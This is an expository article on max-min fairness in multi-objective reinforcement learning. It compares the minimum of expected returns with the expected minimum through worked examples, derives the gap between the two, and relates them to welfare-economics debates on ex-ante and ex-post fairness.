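# Max-min fairness across several rewards in reinforcement learning: the minimum of expected returns and the expected minimum

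## Several rewards, one policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. Each time the agent acts, its environment changes and it receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds, it shifts towards behaviour that earns more total reward. The textbook version has one reward, but many practical problems have several. For example, a reservoir operator wants hydroelectric power and irrigation water but no floods, and a doctor wants a treatment that works without bad side effects. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, an agent receives several rewards at once but must still follow a single course of action.

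Each reward may represent a goal, a user or a group of people. Max-min fairness is one way to settle conflicts between these rewards. It requires the agent to do as well as possible on whichever reward it does worst on.

### The decision process

The usual model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. The multi-objective version changes one thing: the reward at step t is a vector (r_t^1, ..., r_t^K), with one number for each of K objectives. (The superscript is a label here, not a power.)

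Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to control a traffic light at a simulated intersection of four roads, from the north, south, east and west. The state describes the traffic on the lanes, and the action is the next phase of the light. The reward has four components, one per road, each proportional to minus the total waiting time of cars on that road. A green light for one road is usually a red light for another, so improving one component tends to worsen another.

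Rewards arrive at every step, and somebody has to decide how to add them up. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards: a reward that arrives after t steps counts for γ^t times its face value. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. Adding up each objective's discounted rewards over one run gives the return vector:

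G = (G_1, ..., G_K), where G_k = r_0^k + γ r_1^k + γ² r_2^k + ...

The return vector is random because cars arrive at random and the agent may randomise too, so two runs of the same traffic light usually give different totals. The expected return J_k = E[G_k] is the average of G_k over all runs, and is a fixed number for a given policy.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy uses only the current state, which for the traffic light is the current queues. It can be deterministic, with one fixed action for each state, or stochastic, with fixed probabilities over actions in each state. A history-dependent policy may also use the past. A light with such a policy could track how long each road has waited since the morning and favour the one that has waited longest.

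With a single reward these distinctions hardly matter, because a classical theorem guarantees that some deterministic stationary policy is optimal. With several rewards this guarantee no longer holds. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) gives a small example. Suppose the agent's score is the smaller of its two totals at the end of the run, and ignore discounting of the last step. The agent reaches a state where one action gives (4,4) and the other gives (0,5). If it has collected (3,3) so far, the first action is better, because it leads to (7,7) and the second leads to (3,8). If it has collected (5,0), the second action is better, because it leads to (5,5) and the first leads to (9,4). A policy that uses only the state cannot get both cases right, because the state is the same in both. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair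 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the point to scoring rules that sort the totals before weighting them.

### From a vector to a score

Two vectors of returns often cannot be ranked, because each may be higher on a different objective. If policy A is at least as good as policy B on every objective and strictly better on at least one, then A Pareto-dominates B. A policy is Pareto optimal when no other policy dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of all such policies. Discarding dominated policies is uncontroversial, but it does little to determine which policy to choose. Pareto optimality also does not require any balance between objectives. A traffic light that stays green for the north road all day may well be Pareto optimal, since any help for the other roads would delay the north road by a few seconds.

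Picking one policy from the front requires a scalarisation, a function that turns the vector into a single score. When the score is meant to express how well off a set of users is, the function is commonly called a welfare function. The most popular scalarisation is the weighted sum w_1 J_1 + ... + w_K J_K, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. It is popular because weighting the rewards at each step and then adding them up gives the same result as weighting the totals, so an engineer can collapse the reward vector into one number at every step and run any ordinary algorithm on the result. Sometimes the weights also have a plain meaning. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine where different policies extract different minerals. With market prices as weights, the weighted sum is the market value of the minerals extracted.

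Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal, which would make reward vectors unnecessary. Roijers and colleagues answer that even where such a conversion exists, it may be of little use. Standard algorithms rely on the score being a sum of per-step scores, and under a non-linear scalarisation it no longer is. For example, if the reward is (3,0) and then (0,3), without discounting, the smaller total is 3, but the smaller reward at each step is 0. Restoring that property requires adding the history of rewards to the state, which can create too many states for the problem to be tractable.

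### What a weighted sum leaves open

A small example from the same survey, adapted from one that White published in 1982, shows the difficulty. The problem has one state and three actions, and it never ends. At each step, action a1 gives a reward of (3,0), a2 gives (0,3) and a3 gives (1,1). With γ = 0.9, six simple policies perform as follows.

| Policy | Expected returns (J_1, J_2) | Sum with weights ½, ½ | Smaller expected return |
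|---|---|---|---|
| Always a1 | (30, 0) | 15 | 0 |
| Always a2 | (0, 30) | 15 | 0 |
| Always a3 | (10, 10) | 10 | 10 |
| Alternate a1, a2, a1, ... | (15.8, 14.2) | 15 | 14.2 |
| Toss a fair coin between a1 and a2 at every step | (15, 15) | 15 | 15 |
| Toss the coin once, then repeat that action forever | (15, 15) | 15 | 15 |

Always taking a3 seems fair and is Pareto optimal among deterministic stationary policies, but alternating does better on both objectives, here and for any γ above 0.5. The two coin-tossing policies have the same expected returns, so the minimum of those returns is also the same. But their individual runs are very different, so their expected minimums can differ.

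Five of the six policies tie in the third column. An algorithm that maximises the equally weighted sum may therefore return "always a1", which is optimal for that sum but yields no reward on the second objective.

No choice of weights makes an even mix of a1 and a2 the only policy that maximizes the weighted sum. If the agent takes a1 with probability p and a2 otherwise, its expected returns are 30p and 30(1 − p), so the weighted sum is 30[w_1 p + w_2 (1 − p)], which is a straight line in p. The maximum is at p = 1 if w_1 is larger than w_2, and at p = 0 if w_1 is smaller. If the weights are equal, every p gives the same sum.

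The traffic light has the same problem without the artificial symmetry of this example. Park and colleagues sent more cars in from the north and south than from the east and west, and compared an agent trained on the plain average of the four rewards with one trained for max-min. The worst-served road had an expected return of −2397 under the first agent and −1455 under the second (closer to zero is better). The standard deviation across the four roads was 937 under the first and 175 under the second. Equal weights left the busy roads with much lower returns than the others. The max-min method adjusts its weights as it learns, and they averaged 0.43 for the north, 0.30 for the south, 0.15 for the east and 0.12 for the west. Suitable weights depend on the shape of the set of achievable returns, which nobody knows before training. This was one simulated crossing, so the size of the gap may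 not be typical.

In practice, engineers often find weights by hand. They guess a reward function, train, look at the behaviour, and guess again. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, object that this search is half-blind and leaves the engineer to make a decision that belongs to someone else, such as the government that owns the reservoir. Outcomes also need not change in proportion to the weights, so doubling the weight on power output may not double the power. Hayes and colleagues point to two studies of a controller for a wet clutch, which has to engage both quickly and smoothly. The first study used one hand-made reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several scoring functions and found better policies.

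A weighted sum can also miss some trade-offs altogether. In Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test, the agent steers a submarine towards treasures that are worth more the farther away they are, and loses a point with every step. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, trained an agent under eleven weightings on a version with ten Pareto-optimal trade-offs. The agent found only the two extremes, which were to take the nearest treasure or to head for the most valuable one. Maximising a weighted sum is like pushing a straight line against the Pareto front from outside, and where the front curves inwards, the line touches only the ends.

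How much this matters depends on whether the agent may randomise. One trade-off on the Pareto front has a discounted treasure value of 6.78 and a discounted time penalty of 7.46. An agent that goes for the most valuable treasure in about a third of its runs, and for the nearest one otherwise, averages the same treasure value with a time penalty of only about 3.5. But each run still goes to one extreme or the other, and randomising may be unacceptable in some settings, such as medical treatment. The shape of the front also matters. In Shah and Jeewa's second test, a four-room maze with three objectives, linear weights found more trade-offs than a non-linear alternative did.

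### The worst-served objective

Max-min scores a policy by its lowest expected return instead of a weighted sum. The tie disappears in the table's last column, where the two coin-tossing policies score 15 and "always a1" scores 0.

The idea is older than reinforcement learning. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that social and economic inequalities should work "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged", which he called the difference principle. His work gives max-min weaker support than engineers sometimes suppose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* explains that he later considered the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty insufficient to justify the principle by itself, and came to rely mainly on an argument from reciprocity between citizens. That argument does not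 apply to four roads at a crossing, so max-min needs a separate justification there.

The other source is network engineering, where data flows share links of limited capacity. Radunović and Le Boudec (2006), in *A Unified Framework for Max-Min and Min-Max Fairness with Applications*, call an allocation max-min fair if no flow's rate can be raised without lowering another that is already as small or smaller. In their example, one flow has a link of capacity 7, the other has a link of capacity 3, and both then share a link of capacity 8. The fair allocation is (5,3). The allocation (3,3) has the same minimum but wastes capacity. A rule based only on the minimum scores the two equally, so its optimum need not be Pareto optimal. The networking definition breaks such ties by comparing the second-smallest rate, then the third, and so on, but the problem that Park and colleagues solve has no such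 tie-break.

Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) warn in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that a weighted sum can sacrifice some users to raise the total, and that pure max-min can be inefficient because it maximizes only the lowest return. Max-min also requires the objectives to share a scale, because the minimum compares them directly. Waiting times on four roads already share one, but travel time and ticket price can be compared only after someone decides how many minutes a euro is worth.

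### What the practitioner has to decide

A designer who wants an agent to do as well as possible on its worst-served objective must still choose where to take the average. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a traveller who cares about time, cost and comfort. Someone who makes the same journey every day might want these balanced on average over a long period or within each journey, and the two goals require different methods.

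The next choice is the welfare function. The minimum is the strictest option. Softer ones include generalized Gini welfare, a weighted sum of the returns sorted from worst to best, with the largest weight on the worst. The algorithm has to fit both choices. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises an expected sum of per-step rewards, and in general neither the smallest average return nor the average smallest return has that form, so standard code applied without care will optimise something else. The evaluation has to fit both choices too. Each objective's average return is enough to compute the minimum of the averages, but computing the average of the minimums requires the whole return vector of every run.

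## How the two objectives differ, and by how much

To score a policy by its worst-served objective, a designer adds up each objective's rewards over a run, averages over runs, and takes the minimum across objectives. The order of adding and averaging doesn't affect the score, but taking the minimum before either step can change it.

If the minimum comes last, the score is the minimum of expected returns:

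min_k E[G_k]

For a traffic light whose runs are days, this is the average daily return of the road with the worst average.

If the minimum comes after adding up the rewards but before averaging over runs, the score is the expected minimum:

E[min_k G_k]

The worst-served road can now differ from day to day, and the score is the average of the daily minimums.

If the minimum comes before everything else, the score is the per-step minimum:

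E[Σ_t γ^t min_k r_t^k]

Here the worst-served road can change from one step to the next.

These scores have several names. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the minimum of expected returns is an example of "scalarised expected returns" (SER), and the expected minimum is an example of "expected scalarised returns" (ESR). Work on fair allocation, such as *Fair Prophets* (Dütting, Feldman and Molina, 2026), more often uses "ex-ante" and "ex-post". *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) adds "returns of scalarised rewards" for the per-step version, which ordinary single-reward software computes if an engineer gives it the smallest reward at each step.

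### Why the order is always the same

For any policy,

per-step minimum ≤ expected minimum ≤ minimum of expected returns.

The left-hand inequality can be proved by looking at a single run. At every step, each objective's reward is at least as large as the smallest reward at that step, so each objective's discounted total is at least the discounted total of the smallest rewards. This includes the objective with the lowest total, so the discounted sum of the minima is at most the minimum of the discounted sums. Since this holds in every run, it also holds on average.

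The right-hand inequality holds because the smallest return in every run is at most G_1, so the average of the smallest return is at most E[G_1]. The same is true for each of the other rewards, so this average is at most the smallest of the expected returns.

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a concave function's values is at most its value at the average input. A function is concave if its graph never dips below the straight line between any two of its points. The minimum is concave, and so is the geometric mean of the users' returns, the welfare function to which *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) applies the inequality.

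If the score function is not concave, the expected score can exceed the score of the expected returns. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) compares two lotteries under the convex score x_1² + x_2². The first gives (4,3) or (2,3) with equal probability. The second gives (1,3) with probability 0.9 and (10,2) with probability 0.1. Averaging before scoring gives 18 for the first lottery and 12.02 for the second. Scoring before averaging raises these values to 19 and 19.4, so the second lottery now ranks higher. With the minimum as the score, the first lottery ranks higher either way. The minimum of its expected returns is 3, against 1.9 for the second lottery, and its expected minimum is 2.5, against 1.1.

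The inequality also reverses for costs, where the expected maximum is at least as large as the maximum expected cost. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, study where to place a facility when each person's cost is the distance to it. Suppose one person lives at (1,0) and another at (−1,0), and a fair coin decides which home gets the facility. One person then has a cost of 0 and the other a cost of 2. Each person's expected cost is 1, but the larger cost is always 2, so the maximum expected cost is 1 and the expected maximum is 2. This version applies when waiting times at a crossing are used directly, instead of rewards equal to minus the waiting time.

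For a weighted sum, all three scores are equal:

Σ_k w_k E[G_k] = E[Σ_k w_k G_k] = E[Σ_t γ^t Σ_k w_k r_t^k]

Because expectation is linear, a weighted sum of rewards gives the same result whether the weights are applied before or after taking the expectation. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) note in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* that the two criteria also coincide when there is only one objective, since there is nothing to scalarise. An engineer using ordinary reinforcement learning therefore does not have to decide whether to take the expectation before or after combining rewards.

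### The size of the gap

With two objectives, the difference between the expected minimum and the minimum of expected returns has a simple formula. The smaller of two numbers a and b lies half their distance below their midpoint:

min(a, b) = (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2

Let D = G_1 − G_2 be the lead of objective 1 over objective 2 in one run. Applying the identity to the two expected returns gives

min(E[G_1], E[G_2]) = (E[G_1] + E[G_2])/2 − |E[D]|/2.

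Applying it to each run and then averaging gives

E[min(G_1, G_2)] = (E[G_1] + E[G_2])/2 − E|D|/2.

The midpoints are the same, so subtracting leaves

gap = ½ (E|D| − |E[D]|).

E|D| is the average size of the imbalance within a run, regardless of which objective is ahead. |E[D]| is the size of the imbalance after averaging across runs, which lets leads in opposite directions cancel. The gap is half the difference between these two quantities. For example, if objective 1 leads by 10 in half of the runs and trails by 6 in the other half, E|D| is 8 and |E[D]| is 2, so the gap is 3.

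Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues observe in *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks* that ESR, unlike SER, penalises a policy for favouring different objectives in different executions. When the score is the minimum, the formula shows that, between two policies with the same expected returns, each extra point of average imbalance lowers the expected minimum by exactly half a point.

A gap of zero between the two scores does not mean that a policy is fair. If the same objective leads in every run, averaging over runs cancels none of its lead, so the two scores are equal however large the lead is. In the running example, the policy "always a1" gives one objective a lead of exactly 30 in every run and scores 0 under both criteria.

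The distance between the expected minimum and the per-step minimum has the same form. If d_t is the difference between the two rewards at step t, this distance is ½ (E[Σ_t γ^t |d_t|] − E|Σ_t γ^t d_t|), which is half the imbalance that cancels between steps of the same run.

With more than two objectives, let m be the objective with the lowest expected return. The gap is E[G_m − min_k G_k], the average over runs of the difference between objective m's return and the lowest return in that run. This gap depends on the joint distribution of the returns. Suppose that each of two objectives returns 30 in half of the runs and 0 in the other half, so both have an expected return of 15. The expected minimum is 15 if both return 30 in the same runs, 7.5 if they are independent, and 0 if one returns 30 exactly when the other returns 0. Each objective has the same distribution of returns in all three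 cases, so separate histograms would not distinguish them.

### The running example

As a reminder, a1 pays (3,0), a2 pays (0,3) and a3 pays (1,1). With γ = 0.9, five policies score as follows.

| Policy | Minimum of expected returns | Expected minimum | Per-step minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Toss a fair coin between a1 and a2 once, then repeat that action forever | 15 | 0 | 0 |
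| Toss the coin at every step | 15 | about 12.2 | 0 |
| Alternate a1, a2, a1, ... | 14.21 | 14.21 | 0 |
| Start with a1, then always serve the objective with the lower total so far | 15 | 15 | 0 |

"Always a3" and strict alternation involve no chance, so every run is the same and the first two columns must agree.

If the agent tosses the coin once, the return vector is (30, 0) or (0, 30). The lead D, which is the first return minus the second, is 30 or −30, so E|D| = 30 and E[D] = 0. The gap between the two objectives is (E|D| − |E[D]|)/2 = 15, because the minimum of the expected returns is 15 and the expected minimum is 0.

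If the agent tosses the coin at every step, D is a sum of terms +3γ^t or −3γ^t with random signs. Its variance is 9/(1 − γ²), about 47.4, so its standard deviation is about 6.9. D is roughly normal with mean zero, so its average absolute value is about 0.8 standard deviations, or roughly 5.5. The gap is half of that, about 2.8.

The last policy in the table is also deterministic. It begins a1, a2, a2, a1, a2, a1, a1. After step t, the gap between the two returns so far is at most 3γ^t, so it shrinks to zero. The two returns always add up to 30 under this policy, so each ends at 15. No policy can do better on either of the first two criteria, because a minimum cannot exceed half of the total. However, the agent has to remember the returns so far to follow this policy.

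Three of these policies have a minimum of expected returns of 15 because they share the same occupancy measure, which is the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes each action in each state. Here the discounted number of steps is 10, and all three policies split it into 5 for a1 and 5 for a2. An expected return is the sum of the occupancy measure's entries, each multiplied by the reward for that action, so any score that depends only on expected returns is equal for all three. Yet their expected minimums are 0, about 12.2 and 15. Maximising the minimum of expected returns doesn't distinguish between these policies, so which one a user gets depends on how the algorithm's designer turns the occupancy measure into a policy.

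The per-step minimum fails in a different way. It is zero for every policy that uses only a1 and a2, so a perfectly balanced mix of the two scores the same as "always a1". An agent that maximises it will always take a3 and collect 10 for each objective, when it could have collected 15.

Harada, Ito and Sumita (2025) give an even simpler case in *Bandit Max-Min Fair Allocation*. Two agents divide two goods in every round, and both value one good at 1 and the other at a small number ε. If each agent gets one good, the minimum for that round is ε, so always giving the valuable good to the same agent maximizes the sum of per-round minimums. With ε = 0.1 and ten rounds, that agent's total is 10 and the other's is 1. If they took turns, each would total 5.5, and the sum of per-round minimums would still be 1.

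Sometimes the step is the right unit. In an example by Mertens and colleagues, three workers share three tasks that expose them to toxic substances. A worker's daily dose is the toxicity of the task (70, 25 or 10) times one minus the worker's skill (0.75, 0.6 or 0.2), plus some random noise. Ignoring the noise, the largest daily dose is smallest when the most skilled worker does the most toxic task, the next worker does the next task, and the least skilled worker does the mildest. The daily doses are then 17.5, 10 and 8, and over 30 days the first worker accumulates 525. If the first two workers swap tasks on eight of those days, the largest monthly total falls to 444, but the second worker's dose is 28 on each of those eight days. Mertens and colleagues argue that an employer should care about both daily and monthly doses, because a high dose in one day does different harm from low doses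 over months, and none of the three criteria alone accounts for that.

### Gaps that no policy can close

In the running example, an agent can reach 15 on both criteria, so a designer loses nothing by requiring balance within each run. This is because all the randomness comes from the agent's own policy, and the agent can choose not to randomize. When the randomness comes from the environment, the best achievable values of the two criteria can also differ.

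Roijers and colleagues introduced the two criteria in their survey with an example of this kind. The agent starts in state A. Action a1 leads to state B or state C, each with probability ½, and action a2 leads to state D. The first step gives no reward. After that, the agent stays where it is and receives (3,0) at every step in B, (0,3) in C or (1,1) in D. The rewards are the same as in the running example, but here the agent chooses only once.

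Roijers and colleagues score a vector of two returns by their product. With γ = 0.9, action a1 has expected returns of (13.5, 13.5) and a2 has (9, 9). The product of the expected returns is 182.25 for a1 and 81 for a2, so a1 is better. The expected product is 0 for a1, because one of its two returns is zero in every run, and 81 for a2, so a2 is better. The ranking also reverses with the minimum, since the minimum of expected returns is 13.5 for a1 and 9 for a2, while the expected minimum is 0 for a1 and 9 for a2.

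No policy maximizes both objectives. If an agent takes a1 with probability p, its minimum of expected returns is 9 + 4.5p and its expected minimum is 9(1 − p). Raising the minimum of expected returns by 1 therefore lowers the expected minimum by 2.

The loss can be far larger. Fan and colleagues compare a policy that returns (1,0) or (0,1) with equal probability with one that always returns (0.5 − ε, 0.5 − ε). They use the geometric mean, but the minimum gives identical numbers. The minimum of expected returns is 0.5 for the first policy and 0.5 − ε for the second, while the expected minimum is 0 for the first and 0.5 − ε for the second. With ε = 0.01, maximising the minimum of expected returns would therefore favour the first policy, gaining 0.01 on that objective but losing 0.49 in expected minimum. Fan and colleagues chose to maximise expected welfare because they did not want to count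 a policy as fair if it is unfair in every episode.

Work outside reinforcement learning shows how much the best achievable values can differ. In the facility problem of Barak and Talgam-Cohen, a rule places a facility based on where people say they live, and it must ensure that nobody can reduce their own expected distance by lying. If everyone lives on a line, a coin toss between the leftmost and rightmost reported locations meets this condition and minimizes the largest expected distance. For the expected largest distance, the best rule that meets the condition can give 1.5 times the optimum. In spaces with very many dimensions, this difference disappears because the guarantee for either criterion approaches twice the optimum, which is no better than always choosing the same person's location.

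Dütting and colleagues find a larger difference in a problem where n agents arrive one at a time. Each agent has a random value for a resource, and the decision maker must fix that agent's share before seeing the next value. The benchmark is a "prophet" who knows all the values in advance. If the aim is to maximise the smallest expected utility, a decision maker who knows the probability distributions can secure at least half of what the prophet would get. If the aim is to maximise the expected smallest utility, the guarantee falls to 1/n, which the decision maker could get by giving everyone an equal share without looking at the values. Good and bad luck can even out across runs under the first objective, whereas under the second, resources spent too early in a run are gone for the rest of it. These are worst-case guarantees, so the decision maker may do much better on typical instances.

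### When the gap fades and when it persists

The two coin policies have the same expected returns, but their gaps are 15 and about 2.8. The difference is in the number of independent draws that make up a run. When the agent tosses the coin at every step, early luck tends to cancel against later luck before the run is over. Discounting limits this, because it makes the first few tosses count for more than the rest. At γ = 0.9, the first ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight. The closer γ is to 1, the more tosses matter and the smaller the gap becomes relative to the score:

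| γ, with a coin toss at every step | Minimum of expected returns | Expected minimum | Gap as a share of the minimum of expected returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 15 | 12.2 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 150 | 141.5 | 6% |
| 0.999 | 1,500 | 1,473 | 2% |

The last column is close to 0.8 √((1 − γ)/(1 + γ)), except at the lowest discount factor, where the normal approximation is poor. As the discount factor rises, the gap grows from 1.5 to 27, but it shrinks relative to the returns, which grow faster. The gap also shrinks relative to the returns without discounting, because over T steps the returns grow in proportion to T and the gap in proportion to √T.

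The draws also have to be independent. If γ is 0.99 but the agent tosses its coin only once every ten steps and repeats the action in between, the gap is again about 18%, because ten steps at γ = 0.99 discount about as much as one step at γ = 0.9. If the agent tosses only once, the gap is 100% of the score at every discount factor and horizon.

Harada and colleagues prove a similar √T bound for a more realistic problem. A company rents out m items to its users in each of T rounds, and learns what an item is worth to a user only from feedback afterwards. The users' values vary randomly around unknown means. Replacing every realised value by its mean changes the expected minimum of the users' totals by at most the order of m√(T ln T). The totals themselves grow in proportion to T, so the change per round shrinks to zero as T grows. The bound covers randomness in the values, but not the gap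 that arises when an allocation rule picks one user by coin toss in the first round and gives that user every item from then on.

Averaging over several runs has a similar effect to lengthening one run. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024) considers an evaluator who averages over n runs before applying a non-linear score. With the minimum as the score, n = 1 gives the expected minimum, and as n grows the result approaches the minimum of expected returns. For the policy that tosses one coin and sticks with the result, the expected score is 0 with one run, 7.5 with two, 11.3 with ten and 13.8 with a hundred, against a limit of 15. The remaining gap shrinks roughly as 1/√n, the same rate as in the paper's general bound. The gap therefore also depends on how many runs of the policy a user experiences.

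Santos and colleagues show that the difference does not always disappear in infinitely long runs, as earlier work had suggested it would. In one of their counterexamples, the agent chooses between two actions in a starting state, and each action leads to a different state where the agent stays forever. The score is the sum of the squared shares of discounted time that the agent spends in each state, and lower is better because it means a more even spread. At γ = 0.9, an agent that picks between the actions with a fair coin scores 0.415 if the shares are averaged over runs before they are squared, but 0.82 in every actual run. Longer runs don't remove this difference, because the agent never leaves the state it lands in.

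With discounting, any non-linear score can leave a gap of this sort. If the objective is instead the average reward per step over an infinite run, the gap depends on the structure of the environment. In a "unichain" environment, under any fixed deterministic rule for choosing actions, the process ends up circulating in the same set of states wherever it started. The long-run share of time that a stationary policy spends in each state is then the same in every run, so the gap is exactly zero for any bounded, continuous score. A "multichain" environment has several separate regions in which a run can get stuck, and the gap can remain even over an infinite run. States B, C and D in the example by Roijers and colleagues are three such regions.

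Santos and colleagues also added a little noise to three small environments so that a run could get from any state to any other. The gap between the two objectives then disappeared in all three for the long-run average, but it remained with discounting, because a run may spend most of its discounted time in one region before the noise moves it to another.

In the running example, the policy that tosses one coin and sticks to the result keeps a gap between the two objectives however long the run, even though the environment has only one state. This does not contradict the unichain result, because the policy has to remember the toss and so is not stationary. If the designer includes that memory in the state, there are two regions, "heads" and "tails", with no way from one to the other. Counting the environment's states is therefore not enough to rule out a lasting gap, because a controller's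 memory can also create regions that the run cannot leave.

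## Choosing between fairness on average and fairness in each run

When the two criteria rank policies differently, a designer has to decide whether a low average over many runs is worse than a low return in a single run. That depends on who goes through the runs and on whether a good run can make up for a bad one.

### Who goes through the runs

A designer can start by asking whether the policy will run many times on the same parties. Mertens and colleagues describe a company that processes many video-editing jobs every day. It cares about average power consumption, throughput and latency, and one slow job barely changes these, so the minimum of expected returns is a sensible score. A patient, however, usually goes through a treatment only once. Suppose a treatment is equally likely to cure a patient but make them miserable, or to leave them comfortable but ill. Cure rate and comfort may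 both look acceptable on average, although no patient gets an acceptable result. The expected minimum is better here because it uses the lower of the two rewards in each patient's run.

As with the coin policies in the running example, repetition evens out the returns only if the random draws are repeated too. A traffic light that tosses a coin once, when it is installed, and stores the result will favour one road for as long as it is in service.

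Fairness on average also requires that gains and losses carry over from one run to the next. Money usually does, at least for people with savings or credit. In *Fairness in Cooperative Multi-agent Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning using the Expected Scalarized Return*, Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2025) consider a fleet of agents that deliver limited supplies to several types of household, and they want each type to get the same proportion in every run. If the supplies are food, a double ration one week does not make up for having none the week before.

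Finally, some people may take part in only one run even though the policy runs thousands of times. This is easy to overlook when each objective stands for a group. *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cousins, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) considers racial, gender or religious groups, each with its own reward. Each group is present in every run, so its average return is a reasonable way to check whether an institution treats groups equally. But that average is a poor predictor of what happens to a member who takes part only once.

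Both the averages and the individual runs can matter in one application. In another example from Mertens and colleagues, a company wants a low average time per order to keep costs down, but a few customers who wait very long may write reviews that damage its reputation.

### Two opposite claims about fairness

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* argues that maximising expected welfare "cannot theoretically ensure fairness" because the welfare function is non-linear, and that fair treatment requires maximising the welfare of the expected returns. Non-linearity explains why the two criteria differ, but it does not show which one is fair.

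A better argument for the same conclusion is that the expected minimum can favour a policy under which the same party always gets less. Suppose policy A returns (6,14) in every run, and policy B returns (5,15) or (15,5) with equal probability. A has the higher expected minimum, 6 against 5. But over many runs the two parties average 6 and 14 under A, and 10 each under B. If the same parties take part in every run and their returns accumulate, B seems clearly fairer, and the total return is the same.

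Cousins and colleagues also maximise the welfare of expected returns, and they show why fairness should not be judged one action at a time. In their simplest example, one action gives rewards of (1,0) and the other gives (0,1). Tossing a fair coin at every step is the only stationary policy that maximises the smaller expected return, yet each action gives everything to one party. If the first party begins with a one-off reward α, the best policy compensates the other party afterwards. With γ = 0.9 and α = 3, it then rewards the first party with probability ⅓ and the second with probability ⅔, so both have an expected return of 6. The agent compensates only for rewards inside the run, so the designer's choice of starting point affects how much each party receives.

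The policy that tosses one coin and repeats the chosen action forever is a hard test for this position, because it reaches the highest possible minimum of expected returns but in every run leaves one party with nothing. The guarantee in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* therefore covers only averages. The paper's method also does not match its objective. The method makes each action depend on the rewards collected so far, which the objective does not require, because a policy that uses only the state and the step number can match the expected returns of any policy with memory. Remembering past rewards is useful for fairness within a run, but the paper rejects that goal.

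Chouaki and colleagues argue that expected scalarised return can suit fair decisions better. When the score is the minimum, this is the expected minimum. In one of their examples, with numbers filled in, the first policy always returns (10,10), and the second returns (0,20) or (20,2) with equal probability, so its expected returns are (10,11). They score the policies by Nash social welfare, here the product of the two returns. The product of the expected returns is 100 for the first policy and 110 for the second, but the expected product is 100 for the first and 20 for the second. If the score is the minimum instead, the minimum of the expected returns is 10 for both policies, but the expected minimum is 10 for the first and 1 for the second. Chouaki and colleagues consider the first policy fairest because it is fair both in a single execution and on average.

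The single coin scores 0 on the expected minimum, as it should if every run matters. The expected minimum can never exceed the minimum of expected returns, so an expected minimum of 10 ensures that every party averages at least 10. The minimum of expected returns gives no similar guarantee about the expected minimum. Still, policy A shows that the expected minimum may protect averages less well than a criterion aimed at them.

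Chouaki and colleagues concede that expected Nash welfare can select a policy with expected returns of (10,10) over one with (10,11), even though (10,11) Pareto-dominates (10,10). They suggest comparing whole distributions of returns by stochastic dominance instead of averages. In the simplest form of stochastic dominance, one distribution dominates another if it is at least as likely to exceed every threshold and more likely to exceed some.

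### The value of a fair lottery

Welfare economists have argued about the same choice for decades, under the names "ex ante" and "ex post". John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that society should rank lotteries by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, where a utility is a number for how well off someone is. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 with an example that Epstein and Segal (1992) describe in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*. A government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, and it can either give the good to one of them or toss a coin to decide who gets it. If society is indifferent about who gets the good, Harsanyi's assumptions make the two policies equally good. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both citizens a fair chance.

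The table shows this choice alongside some others, with utilities from *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009). Each pair gives Ann's utility and then Bob's, and heads and tails are equally likely.

| Prospect | Heads | Tails | Minimum of expected utilities | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets the good | (4,0) | (4,0) | 0 | 0 |
| A coin decides who gets it | (4,0) | (0,4) | 2 | 0 |
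| Even split | (2,2) | (2,2) | 2 | 2 |
| Both win or both lose | (4,4) | (0,0) | 2 | 2 |
| Only Ann takes a risk | (4,2) | (0,2) | 2 | 1 |

Diamond's judgement supports the minimum of expected utilities, which rises from 0 to 2 when the coin replaces the gift to Ann, while the expected minimum stays at 0. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, apply the example to two patients with an equal claim to one kidney. They point out that no "thoroughly ex post" theory can favour the lottery, because such a theory values each final outcome without regard to its probability and then combines those values. The lottery's final outcomes are no better than the outcome of giving the kidney directly to one patient.

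This argument supports the single coin in the running example less than it may seem to. A kidney is indivisible, but an agent can divide its actions over time and bring both objectives to 15 in every run. Diamond's example gives a reason to toss a coin when somebody must lose, but not when an even split is available. The minimum of expected utilities does not distinguish the coin toss from the even split, as both score 2.

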